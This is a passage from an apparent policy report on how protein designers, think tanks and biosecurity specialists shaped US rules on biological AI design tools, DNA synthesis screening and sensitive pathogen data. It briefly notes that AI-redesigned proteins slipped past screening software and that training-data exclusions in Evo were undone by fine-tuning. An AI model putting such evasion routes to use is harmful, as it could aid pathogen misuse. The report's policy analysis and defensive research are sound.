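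The clearest possible follow-ups involve the people and organisations behind the workshop. In September 2025, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera and Mackelprang, 2025) made further recommendations for EBRC on the same subject. Sentinel Bio paid for a database of 1,196 biological AI models, described in Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models*, although that project built on a 2024 collaboration. CEPI is working with Sentinel Bio to build safeguards into its AI platform for vaccine development. All of this could be useful, but none of it shows that the workshop changed government policy.

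The workshop's timing probably limited its effect on policy, because any Biden appointees who came had ten days left in office and their successors had taken no part in the discussion.

### What happens when a think tank speaks for researchers

Most scientists who take part in these meetings never write to an official themselves. A think tank or other non-profit organisation decides whom to invite, runs the discussion, writes the summary and takes the result to government. Each of these steps gives the organisation some control over which views officials hear.

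The choice of participants matters most. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center made recommendations on governing biological AI tools, among many other subjects, in *Deterrence by Resilience*. They thanked nine core advisers, most of them former officials or biosecurity specialists, including the synthetic biologist Drew Endy and Jason Matheny, who was president of RAND when it advised on the 2023 order. None of the nine was known mainly for protein design. The team also consulted many scholars and company founders, so protein designers may well have contributed, but others decided how to use their advice.

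A broker can also influence a discussion before it starts. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, brought together experts from universities, industry and government to discuss AI and biology. Participants received three papers in advance, the first written by the institute's head of AI and national security. Such papers help people from different fields, such as a virologist and a software engineer, discuss the same problem, but they also make participants more likely to discuss it as the host sees it.

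Helena's 2023 meeting lasted two and a half days at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy, and its main product was a "Chairperson's Statement". Helena says that Mark Dybul, a health policy specialist and Helena member, wrote it with "robust input" from those present. The title makes it fairly clear that the text is the chair's, but readers can't tell which participants agreed with which parts.

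In February 2025 RAND and NTI gathered about 25 experts in Paris. RAND's summary, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, lists eight actions that participants proposed. The list shows that at least one participant suggested each action, not that the whole group endorsed all eight. In January 2026 RAND and Helena held a two-day workshop in Washington for 22 people, including AI researchers, biotechnology executives and ethicists. RAND published *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) four months later.

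Rivera and colleagues recommended assessing both the risks and the benefits of protein design tools. *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, which Cherian and Hebbeler wrote for CEPI, described the same report as calling for "deeper analysis of the potential benefits". Both had co-written the report, and they mentioned the risks elsewhere in the article, so they probably didn't intend to mislead anyone. But CEPI wants to use AI design to make vaccines faster, and someone who read only its version would get a rosier idea of what the workshop had asked for.

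Brokers have the best chance of affecting policy when an agency already wants their help. For its work with NIST on screening standards, EBRC held six online workshops, a two-day in-person meeting and many smaller conversations. Its report includes NIST's draft guide for DNA suppliers as an annex. Officials were therefore already writing guidance on the subject participants were discussing, and could use technical corrections in the draft. By contrast, the Washington workshop produced recommendations for scientists, policy staff and funders in general, and no particular official had to respond.

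Researchers gain a lot from a broker's help. Few laboratory heads have time to follow every federal notice, and fewer know which official is drafting the next one. A broker can work on a problem for years, gather views from many laboratories and DNA companies, and turn them into something an agency can use. Scientists may also speak more frankly about a dangerous weakness in a private meeting than in a signed letter.

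Protein designers lose control over how others present their views. A summary written to show common ground will tend to emphasise DNA screening over the harder question of whether to restrict biological AI models, on which designers disagree. Officials may then believe designers agree more than they do.

Readers of these reports may also count the same opinion several times. Sentinel Bio helped fund the Rosetta Commons fellowship, was a partner in the workshop and commissioned the later database. RAND has held meetings with both NTI and Helena, and Rivera was first author of both the workshop's recommendations and EBRC's later paper. This overlap is not improper in such a small field, but agreement among several reports is weaker evidence of a consensus when the same people and funders were involved in them. Designers can avoid part of the problem by signing a text themselves, which at least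 shows who accepted the final wording.

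## What have protein designers' articles and public pledges achieved?

Three months after the Seattle summit, David Baker and George Church published the designers' best-known policy proposal, a one-page editorial in *Science*. They wanted manufacturers worldwide to screen and log every DNA sequence they make. Conversations at the summit inspired the editorial, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis*. Church, who sits on the institute's advisory board, had proposed universal screening 20 years earlier.

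Baker and Church thought screening alone might not be enough, because AI can design a protein that resembles nothing in nature and therefore nothing in a screening database. They proposed that manufacturers also store their synthesis records in repositories, encrypted where necessary to protect trade secrets. Investigators could search these records only in an emergency and under criteria agreed beforehand. Synthesis machines, including benchtop models, would also have to check each new sequence before making it.

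They expected logging to work partly because biology is difficult. They argued that nobody is likely to produce a dangerous agent at the first attempt, so records of earlier attempts should help investigators find the source. But nobody would search the records until there was an emergency, and by then the attacker might have succeeded. Logging would probably do more to identify, and perhaps deter, an attacker than to stop one.

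Baker and Church were much less keen on rules for AI models. They warned that overly restrictive AI regulation could hold back protein design, and thought the risks of its specialised tools should be easier to manage than those of AI in general. They preferred that an international group, such as the DNA companies' consortium, the IGSC, take the lead and work with governments. They also asked funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse to withhold new methods.

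OSTP published its screening framework in April 2024, three months after the editorial, and required suppliers to keep records for at least three years. It is hard to credit Baker and Church with that requirement, because Biden had ordered the framework before they wrote and the IGSC's members already kept their records for eight years. OSTP did not adopt the unusual part of the editorial, its plan for sealed repositories, and left the records with each supplier. Recordkeeping has remained on the agenda, and it was one of the two demands in the June 2026 letter to Congress that FAI published.

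### The March 2024 commitments

On 8 March 2024, protein designers launched a public pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI …* (2024), at a conference in Boston. Only researchers who develop AI for predicting or designing biological molecules could sign it, GeekWire (2024) reported, but anyone could join a separate list of supporters.

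More than 90 researchers had signed the pledge by launch day, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) put the total at 154, from 28 countries. The pledge's own list had 186 signatories by 24 April 2025, so most signed within about a week of the launch. The comparison is rough because Rosetta Commons' total includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the former White House official Raj Panjabi, whom the pledge's list names only as supporters.

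The signatories were well placed to get officials' attention. Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was a member. No Google DeepMind researchers signed at first, but two had by April 2025. At least six signatories worked at institutions in China, where a US rule on AI models would have had little force. The supporters included biosecurity specialists, such as Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and people from the DNA synthesis industry.

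The signatories made ten commitments. They promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, to help improve the screening, and to keep evaluating their own software for risks. They promised to limit the release of any model that posed a serious risk they couldn't resolve. They also promised to discuss risks at regular secure meetings and to report worrying research practices.

Each signatory could carry out these promises in whatever way was "appropriate for them", and the organisers did not plan to enforce them. Signatures also did not commit the signatories' universities or companies. *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research* described the commitments as long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions. That is a fair description of most of them, but the promise about buying DNA is quite specific. That promise added little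 burden for many American signatories, since OSTP announced much the same condition for federally funded researchers seven weeks later.

Press coverage of the launch reported that the researchers hoped to head off burdensome government regulation as well as misuse. The pledge doesn't mention that hope, though the researchers wrote that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. They were more open to regulating DNA synthesis, and suggested that signatories could support policies that require screening. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun said he wanted controls on synthesis machines, not on AI research.

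There is a reasonable case for letting designers govern themselves. Ian Haydon, the Institute for Protein Design's head of communications, who helped prepare the pledge, told GeekWire that rules suited to chatbots or hospital AI wouldn't necessarily work in molecular biology. He also said the organisers had explicitly modelled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up guidelines for genetic engineering. Designers know better than most officials what their tools can do, and a professional community can reach colleagues in countries that would never adopt the same law. Self-governance is also a normal part of American biosafety, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance.

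Mark Dybul, who chaired Helena's 2023 meeting, called the pledge a good start and said he would sign it, but he wanted government action and rules, not just voluntary guidance. A careless or malicious developer can decline to sign a voluntary pledge. Even a conscientious signatory has to decide whether their own model is too dangerous to publish, when their career may depend on publishing it.

The pledge reached officials, since NIST mentioned it when asking for public views later in 2024. Companies also cite it as evidence that they are responsible. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) tells investors that several senior staff have signed and that the company regularly talks to policymakers.

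Nobody checks whether signatories behave differently from other designers. In the field's best-known example of restraint, the developers of Evo, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The pledge can't have caused this, because their first paper on Evo came out in February 2024, before the pledge. It is also hard to show that the pledge forestalled regulation. The United States still has no general rule requiring designers to test a biological AI model before publishing it, but Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order explains this at least as well as the designers' promises do.

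### What did biosecurity specialists ask for in reply?

In August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues made a much more demanding proposal in their *Science* article *AI and biosecurity*. They asked governments to require safety tests for the most advanced biological AI models before release. Most of the ten authors worked in health policy, medicine, law or biosecurity, though three had also helped to create Evo.

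They praised the March commitments as a crucial first step, and two of them, Inglesby and Cicero, had joined the list of supporters. But they pointed out that society doesn't rely on scientists' promises alone to protect volunteers in medical research or to contain live Ebola virus. Developers are under pressure to publish quickly and often know little about biosecurity. Developers also had no standard way to assess a new model's risks.

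Under the proposal, a US agency could require an independent evaluation of a model and impose safety measures if necessary, regardless of who had funded the research. Openness would be the default. The authors thought the United States was a promising place to start because American researchers did so much of the work. Of the 20 biological models trained with the most computing power, 18 had a US author.

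The rules would initially cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and very large amounts of biological data. They would also cover models trained with less computing but on especially sensitive data that few people could obtain, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. The computing threshold was a thousand times higher than Biden's threshold for biological models, and about 170 times what the largest model in Epoch AI's survey had used. The rules would therefore leave out almost every existing protein design tool, and the test for sensitive data would matter more than the one for computing.

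Bloomfield and colleagues also answered Baker and Church. They strongly supported compulsory DNA screening, but rejected the argument that controlling the step from digital design to physical DNA would be enough. No country legally required screening at the time, and they thought a skilled attacker might evade it even if one did. They were a little unfair to Baker and Church, who had called screening and logging a practical barrier, not a complete defence. But designers who oppose controls on models need DNA controls to work very well, and Bloomfield and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt they would.

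The US government has not adopted the proposal. NIST asked for views on the safety of biological models later in 2024, but the article had acknowledged that the government had already set up an institute to evaluate advanced AI. Trump's July 2026 research policy leaves purely computational work largely alone.

At a House of Representatives hearing on 17 December 2025, Pannu (2025), one of the article's two lead authors, asked lawmakers to give NIST's AI testing body the resources to track the benefits and risks of AI for biology, and to pass a law on gene synthesis. This shows access to Congress, but Pannu may have been invited because of wider work on biosecurity rather than the article.

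The Microsoft-led paper on AI-redesigned proteins, which *Science* published in October 2025, had a more practical purpose. Some of its authors could fix the gaps they had found in DNA companies' screening software, and they did so without waiting for a government to act. This is the clearest case of a signatory acting on one of the March 2024 commitments, to help improve screening, although Horvitz had started the project before the pledge.

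The paper came too late to have prompted the new federal screening policy, which Trump had ordered five months earlier. The idea that AI made the old rules inadequate was also already familiar in Washington. In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, named AI-powered protein design among the developments that required new biosecurity practices and complained that the government had taken 13 years to update its guidance on DNA screening. The Microsoft paper could still have influenced the wording of the policy that the White House issued in November 2026, but outsiders would need to see the earlier drafts to find out.

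### Should scientists restrict the most sensitive biological data?

In February 2026 several of the same specialists turned from AI models to the data behind them. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, summarised them:

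- **Level 0:** ordinary biological data, with no restrictions.
- **Level 1:** basic viral data such as genetic sequences, available to anyone who logs in.
- **Level 2:** data on the traits of animal viruses, such as the ability to jump between species.
- **Level 3:** data on the traits of human viruses, such as transmissibility.
- **Level 4:** data on enhanced human viruses, with the strictest controls.

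The authors wanted most biological data to stay open, and they focused on new data that AI developers did not yet have. They worried mainly about specialised models. Pannu told Axios that the concern was not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

Data might be easier to control than models. Developers in many countries publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore focused on the training data that capable models need. The National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), also expect biological AI tools to keep depending on large datasets. Little good data currently connects a pathogen's genetic sequence to traits such as virulence. This limits what current models can do,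 and it means governments still have time to decide who should get such data.

Some developers already voluntarily leave sensitive data out of training. The teams behind Evo 2 (Evo's successor) and the protein model ESM3 both excluded certain viral sequences. Pannu complained that developers had to make their own best guess about what to exclude because they had no expert-backed guidance.

Leaving public data out of one model offers only partial protection. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering protein models' training data was effective and selective, but that further training by someone else might undo the effect. The finding strengthens the argument for controlling sensitive data at its source, but only for data that isn't public yet.

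News reports said that more than 100 researchers supported the proposal, but it is safer to attribute the five levels only to the article's 12 authors. The abstract says that after a conference for Asilomar's 50th anniversary, the larger group endorsed an appeal about the misuse of biological AI. Researchers could endorse that general appeal without agreeing on who should need permission to see which dataset.

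A University of Virginia author who liked the proposal raised an objection in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), asking what the levels would have done in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attached to human cells. Vaccine developers used such data to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of this work might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

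Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the problem and suggested that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. But a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before it had met. The Virginia author concluded that any exception must work quickly, without long deliberation. This objection is strong against a system that depends on a committee, but weaker against one whose exceptions begin automatically.

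Other researchers worry about who would lose access. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reported fears that badly designed safeguards would hold back scientists in poorly funded laboratories, who depend on open software to study disease. A vetting system would probably be easier for a researcher at Johns Hopkins than for one at a small institute unknown to the reviewers. Many scientists also think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the same tools can speed up work on diagnostics and treatments. If they are right, every restriction would weaken some defenses as well as inconvenience researchers.

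The U.S. government has also received the opposite request from Congress's National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Its *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* recommended a single point of entry where researchers could find high-quality biological data, along with standards to make the data ready for AI. A government could build such a system and still restrict access to a small part of it. Judd (2026) tried to combine the two aims in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for EBRC that called for better-connected data, with managed access because some of it is risky.

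Others had proposed restricting data before the *Science* article. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) had suggested leaving virus and toxin data out of training, and Pannu had asked for an OSTP framework on data controls seven weeks before the article came out. The article added a specific scheme that people could criticise and amend. By August 2026, the report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues had a section on data restrictions, separate from the one on biological AI tools. But the main federal biosecurity policies of 2026 deal with DNA orders and pathogen research, and neither introduced the article's five levels.

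### Do articles set the agenda more often than they shape the text?

Protein designers' articles and pledges have probably made a difference, but a smaller one than it appears. US policy contains neither Baker and Church's sealed repositories nor the five data levels, distinctive proposals whose adoption would have been the best evidence that the articles influenced policy wording. There is better evidence that the designers helped set the agenda, because NIST pointed to their pledge and Pannu took the idea of data controls to Congress. Even so, officials could have heard most of these ideas elsewhere. RAND, for example, had asked the Senate for compulsory DNA screening four months before Baker and Church wrote their article.

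A journal article is also poorly suited to changing the text of a rule. In one page, Baker and Church could argue that companies should log DNA orders, but not work out who would pay for the repositories or which emergencies would justify a search. OSTP's change to its framework between April and September 2024 concerned exactly which sequences suppliers had to treat as dangerous. A DNA company could easily raise a question like that in an email, with examples from its own orders. Influence on wording is also harder to see, especially in a policy without a public docket, so a lack of evidence for it is a weaker sign that there was none than it would be for an ordinary regulation.

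Authors who want a particular rule usually have to keep pushing for it after they publish. Five of the 12 people who proposed the data levels had also written the 2024 article on testing models, and one of the five testified to Congress between the two publications. If the government eventually restricts sensitive data, it will be difficult to tell how much the data-levels proposal contributed and how much was due to the same few people raising the subject for years.

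## What did researchers say when the US government asked about biological AI models in 2024?

In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute, the testing body that the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, asked scientists how the US government should handle biological AI models. It published a request for information (RFI) on 4 October and took replies until 3 December. OSTP had collected feedback on its screening framework by email, but NIST promised to post every relevant reply unchanged in a public docket. Outsiders can therefore see who asked for what, but not what officials thought of the requests.

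The institute asked about "chem-bio" models, meaning AI models that help to analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. That covers protein design tools, but also software for designing drug molecules and automated laboratories that run their own experiments. Officials worried that tools which speed up drug discovery could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen, or one that existing safeguards would miss. They asked five groups of questions:

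1. How can anyone test a model for dangerous abilities, and can one test work for many kinds of model?
2. How can developers prevent misuse, for example by controlling training data or a model's weights?
3. What new risks appear when people combine several models, or connect them to an automated laboratory?
4. Do these models strengthen or weaken existing safeguards such as synthesis screening?
5. What research is most urgent, and how should scientists, companies and governments work together?

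In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information Related to Responsible Development* (2024), officials said that the answers would help them develop ways to assess and reduce the risks. NIST does not seem to have published a count of the replies or sorted them by type of respondent. At least six groups posted their own:

- Protein designers: members of Rosetta Commons, in Curtis, Johnson and colleagues' *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations for Chemical* (2024).
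- Other biological engineers: EBRC, with contributions from its security working group.
- Biosecurity specialists: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024).
- AI companies: the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024). The forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.
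- Campaigners for AI regulation: the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024).
- University policy researchers: Batalis and Venkatram's *RFI Response* (2024), from Georgetown's CSET.

These six may not be typical of everyone who replied, since groups that post their letters online tend to do policy work regularly.

### How did the protein designers write their reply?

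Samuel Curtis, then the Rosetta Commons biosecurity fellow, wrote the designers' reply with a doctoral student, a postdoctoral researcher and a research professor at three American universities. They drew partly on a biosecurity roundtable at the Rosetta Commons summer conference in Washington state in August, before NIST issued the RFI. They also drew on a November workshop in Copenhagen about the RFI and on written feedback from other researchers in the field.

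The authors also ran a two-minute survey. They put a QR code on an auditorium screen at the Copenhagen conference, then shared the survey on the association's Slack. The association has hundreds of members, but no more than 54 people answered any question. About three-quarters of the responses came in during the conference, so the US government was mostly getting the opinions of scientists in Europe.

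Most respondents were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident they could judge the risks of their own work. Roughly half had seen at least one published paper whose safety or security implications concerned them. Respondents disagreed widely about whether safety could ever justify limiting access to a protein design tool. Most did not consider developers' past justifications for such limits credible.

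Google DeepMind was the main source of this distrust. It had withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts whether a mutation is harmful, saying it wanted to prevent unsafe uses. *Nature* then published the company's AlphaFold 3 without its code or weights. After scientists complained in an open letter, a Google DeepMind employee announced that the company would release the weights within six months. Some researchers concluded that safety had not been the only reason for withholding them. The survey can't show whether they were right, but it suggests that officials who restrict a model for security reasons will have to explain their reasons unusually well.

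The respondents' confidence in their own judgement deserves some caution. When Curtis and colleagues asked how people had evaluated biosecurity risks in practice, some described checks on individual proteins, such as comparing them with known toxins, but nobody described assessing an AI model. Many respondents may have used these models rather than developed them, as Curtis and colleagues pointed out, so they may never have had a model to assess.

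Jeffrey Gray, the director of Rosetta Commons, endorsed the reply, but Rosetta Commons said the reply was not an official position of the association or its member institutions. It is better evidence of what some engaged protein designers thought than of what the whole field wanted.

### What did the designers ask for?

Curtis and colleagues argued that officials could not simply copy the tests that AI companies use on chatbots. A company can check whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests because the wording of a request often indicates what the user wants. A protein model receives a string of amino acids or a set of coordinates, which gives no indication of the user's purpose. A structure-prediction model that refused to predict certain structures would also fail at its main task.

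A single test for all biological models would not work either. RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 2, for example, handle the three successive steps of a typical design project. Their inputs and outputs differ, so a test for one can't simply be run on another.

The designers objected most firmly to computing power as a measure of risk for biological models, calling it "especially flawed." Their best example was GEMME, one of the most effective models for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, an ability that worries biosecurity specialists. Anyone can train GEMME on a typical laptop in minutes, so Biden's threshold of 10²³ operations would not have covered it. This is a strong argument against using computing power alone, but it does not show that the largest models are safe.

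Curtis and colleagues knew of four models whose developers had evaluated the risks or taken precautions: Evo, AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Protein Set Transformer, which analyses virus genomes. The developers' methods ranged from interviewing outside experts to measuring how well a model predicted the effects of viral mutations. As far as the group could tell, none of the developers had decided in advance which results would require them to add safeguards or hold a model back.

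Researchers wanted officials to concentrate on the few models that could reliably be used to give a pathogen dangerous traits, instead of working from a list of named pathogens. They said evaluators should consider how much a model adds to what people can already do by other means, who might plausibly attempt an attack, and how hard it is to turn a computer design into a weapon.

The designers also wanted evidence of risk before any restrictions. They acknowledged that nobody had good evidence about the risks of in silico research, which means their condition could delay restrictions for years. They partly addressed this problem by calling for biosecurity evaluations to be a top priority. They also suggested that researchers use government toolkits and expert advice to assess the risks before building a model.

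The researchers asked for more action on synthesis screening, and sooner. They expected current software to get worse at spotting dangerous proteins as AI design improves. Protein designers could help to build software that predicts what an unfamiliar protein does, for example whether it would bind to the same target in the body as a known toxin. The researchers asked the federal government to speed up this work with grants, partnerships and competitions. The field has held a regular contest in predicting protein structures since 1994. Protein designers would be obvious candidates for the grants, so they stood to benefit from the proposal, but they also have the right skills. The researchers conceded that getting every supplier in the world to screen, and tracking orders, might be more urgent than better software.

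Finally, the researchers asked for a larger role in making policy. They argued that even non-binding guidance matters to scientists because it can influence which projects get funding. But scientists have little time for policy work and little to gain from it, and the non-profit organisations that take part instead may not represent them well. The researchers suggested policy fellowships that fit a scientific career, properly paid advisory roles, National Academies studies, and short surveys combined with longer interviews.

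The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also told the institute that developers of biological models had "largely been absent" from the institute's task force on chemical and biological risks, and urged it to recruit some. The Center wanted tighter controls than the designers did, so a shared interest in light regulation can't explain why it agreed with them on this point.

### Where did the replies disagree?

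The table compares five of the replies. A "capability threshold" is a level of ability at which a model would need extra safeguards.

| Question | Curtis and colleagues (Rosetta Commons) | EBRC | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Frontier Model Forum | Center for AI Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models matter? | The few that could reliably give pathogens dangerous traits | Those above capability thresholds, which NIST should set with scientists | Those with dangerous claimed abilities, highly sensitive training data, or over 10²³ operations of training | Mainly general-purpose models used together with biological ones | "Certain" models, not specified |
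| Test before release? | Yes for those few, with risk assessment from the planning stage; no call for a legal requirement | Extra review of risky publicly funded proposals, and safeguards before release | Yes, plus a review before development | More research on tests; no rule on release | Mandatory evaluations; timing not specified |
| Restrict access or weights? | Reluctant; others must still be able to build on the model | Possible in some cases; doubtful about restricting public data | Yes for dangerous models, while most stay open | No position | Consider licences for some models |
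| Who should pay? | Federal money for screening research; outside support for access controls | Government investment in tests | Government grants with money reserved for outside evaluators | NIST investment in tests; research funds | Government investment in tests and safeguards |
| Control the model or synthesis? | Both, but synthesis is a priority | Both | Mainly models and data, since screening may fall behind | No position on synthesis rules | Both, with mandatory screening |

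The clearest disagreement was about computing power, though it was narrower than the table suggests. The two groups disagreed about whether size alone should trigger a review. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept Biden's computing threshold because the largest models are generally the most capable. It also accepted that a small model could be the most dangerous, so it proposed two other triggers. Under these, even a model that runs on a laptop, such as GEMME, could face a review if its developers claimed it had a dangerous ability or used highly sensitive data. Even people who favoured a threshold were evidently unsure where to put it. Four months earlier, Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of the Center had co-written the *Science* article that set its threshold a thousand times higher than Biden's.

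The Center also proposed the most practical test. It wanted developers of protein and genome design models to report, as a safety test, how accurately their models predict the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Laboratory scientists have already measured how well many variants of certain proteins work, and a public collection called ProteinGym holds 217 datasets of these measurements. Developers already use them to show how accurate their models are, so reporting the results for viruses would take developers little extra work.

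Batalis and Venkatram pointed out that the physics that makes a protein stable is the same for a medicine and a toxin, so any model that can stabilise one can stabilise the other. A model tested only for harmful abilities might therefore pass simply because it is bad at everything. The developers of ESM3 had partly dealt with this by testing both viral and non-viral proteins. When they left certain viral sequences out of the training data, the model got worse at the viral proteins without losing too much elsewhere. But most good models will do well on both kinds of protein, and someone will still have to decide whether their benefits outweigh the danger.

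The specialists disagreed about how to test. EBRC wanted the government to prioritize measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model compared with working without it. The Johns Hopkins Center thought such trials suited chatbots, which mostly make existing knowledge easier to use, but not biological models on their own, because those might generate dangerous designs that nobody had thought of before. The Center also warned against trying to make a model produce such a design as a test, since an attacker could use the result as instructions. It suggested harmless stand-ins, such as testing whether a model could make a safe microbe spread more easily.

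Two of the groups drew different lessons from the same experiment, in which Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to explain how to use the Rosetta software to design a protein drug against the coronavirus. The Johns Hopkins Center cited the result as evidence that a chatbot could give step-by-step instructions for a protein design tool. Curtis and colleagues found that the instructions were mostly material from existing online tutorials, with some mistakes added. They concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to help a knowledgeable or determined attacker much. Spotting the errors took people who knew Rosetta, which shows what designers can add to a policy discussion. But the group's conclusion about GPT-4 is a poor guide to current models, which are far better at writing and running scientific software.

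The most important evidence on access to weights was what happened to Evo. Its developers had published the weights, and within weeks other researchers had trained the model further on the kinds of virus the developers had deliberately left out of its training data. The Johns Hopkins Center concluded that developers who rely on built-in safeguards should not release the weights of a potentially dangerous model openly, but could let approved researchers use it through a controlled service. EBRC described the same events but reported that experts were divided over restricting training data. Curtis and colleagues described the precautions Evo's developers had taken, including consulting experts in other fields, but did not mention the later training on viruses.

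Evo shows that leaving data out of training doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. The designers' concern about closing models was still fair, because scientists need the code and weights to check published results and build new tools. A controlled service often doesn't let them change a model's inner workings. A small university laboratory may also be unable to keep such a service running for years, and if it shut down, nobody could use the model. The Center accepted that most biological models should stay open, so the two groups disagreed mainly about a small number of exceptions.

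Restricting data drew more opposition. The Center wanted controls on new data such as which mutations help a dangerous virus spread or escape immunity. Some of the same specialists later developed this idea into the five data levels of 2026. EBRC thought that controls on publicly developed data were probably not feasible, because researchers around the world would have to change how they work. Other laboratories might also repeat the experiments to get the data. Batalis and Venkatram warned that a model trained without data on a class of dangerous molecules might fail to avoid them. They asked NIST to set standards that would make biological data easier to combine and use. Curtis and colleagues suggested that well-run central databases could serve both security and ease of use, since their managers could screen sensitive entries and track how people used the data.

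Researchers agreed more about money. Unlike chatbots, which come from a few rich companies, hundreds of biological models come from universities and small firms. The Johns Hopkins Center expected many of these developers to have limited awareness of biosecurity and little incentive to spend their own money on tests. It proposed that government grants include extra money that researchers could spend only on outside evaluators. Curtis and colleagues similarly asked for help with access controls. Paying for this work would have been an uncontroversial first step for the government.

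Finally, the groups expected different things from synthesis screening. The Johns Hopkins Center doubted that it could keep up, since new design models were appearing every week and each might produce harmful sequences that no database contained. Screening companies might even have to generate dangerous sequences to learn to recognise them. The Microsoft-led study of October 2025 later gave some support to both sides, finding that AI designs could get past screening tools, as the Center had said, and that designers could help to improve those tools, as Curtis and colleagues had said.

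### What happened to the replies?

The docket closed four weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election and seven weeks before he revoked Biden's AI order. Anyone at the institute who wanted to act on the replies had little time before the leadership changed.

The closest thing to a result of the RFI was the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, the institute's guidance on preventing misuse of powerful AI models, published in mid-January 2025. It had a new appendix on chemical and biological misuse, according to the notice in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025). The appendix came after the RFI, but the institute said its other changes drew on comments about the first draft, which it had collected separately. The RFI replies may have changed some of the appendix's wording, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) had already asked for a section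 on biological models when commenting on the first draft.

In March 2025, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) supported the new draft in its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document*, but asked the institute to work with scientists to better describe the risks of specialised biological design tools and find ways to reduce them. EBRC had made much the same request in its reply to the 2024 RFI.

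In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on helping American companies and less on regulation. CAISI still worked on biosecurity, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons, so the researchers' replies remained relevant.

Even so, NIST does not appear to have published any response to the replies, or any evaluation, guidance or report that credits them. Its online announcement of the RFI, last updated in February 2025, still lists the comment period as open. A year after the deadline, Pannu asked Congress to fund CAISI's work on biology, which suggests that the institute had not turned the replies into a well-funded programme.

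Officials may have used the replies privately. The RFI did not promise a published response, and the government doesn't publish all of its work on biological threats. A staff member who read about GEMME, for example, might have argued against a computing threshold in a meeting that left no public record.

Federal policy is now closer to what the designers wanted than to what the Johns Hopkins Center wanted. The computing threshold ended because Trump revoked Biden's whole executive order, and the government has concentrated on screening DNA orders, which was already federal policy before the RFI. There is no sign that the designers' reply caused either outcome.

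## Did comments on wider AI policy in 2023 to 2025 change what was adopted?

Protein designers wrote a detailed reply when the government asked about biological AI models in late 2024. They do not appear to have replied as a group to any of four broader AI notices, published between December 2023 and February 2025, that covered biology among many other subjects. Individual designers may have replied, particularly to the White House, which received more than 10,000 comments on one notice. Most of the published advice about biology came from biosecurity specialists. EBRC replied to at least two of the notices.

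The way agencies request comments may explain part of this. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared public comments on AI in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied significantly, partly because governments publicised and designed their requests differently. NIST asked about the designers' own software in its notice on biological models. The broader notices dealt mostly with general-purpose AI, and a busy laboratory head could easily have ignored them.

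### What did specialists ask for in early 2024?

NIST asked for advice by 2 February 2024 on its duties under Biden's AI order. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. They named two of the best-known protein design tools, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, and worried that such tools might eventually help someone design a more dangerous agent, or replace a restricted agent with one that DNA screening would miss.

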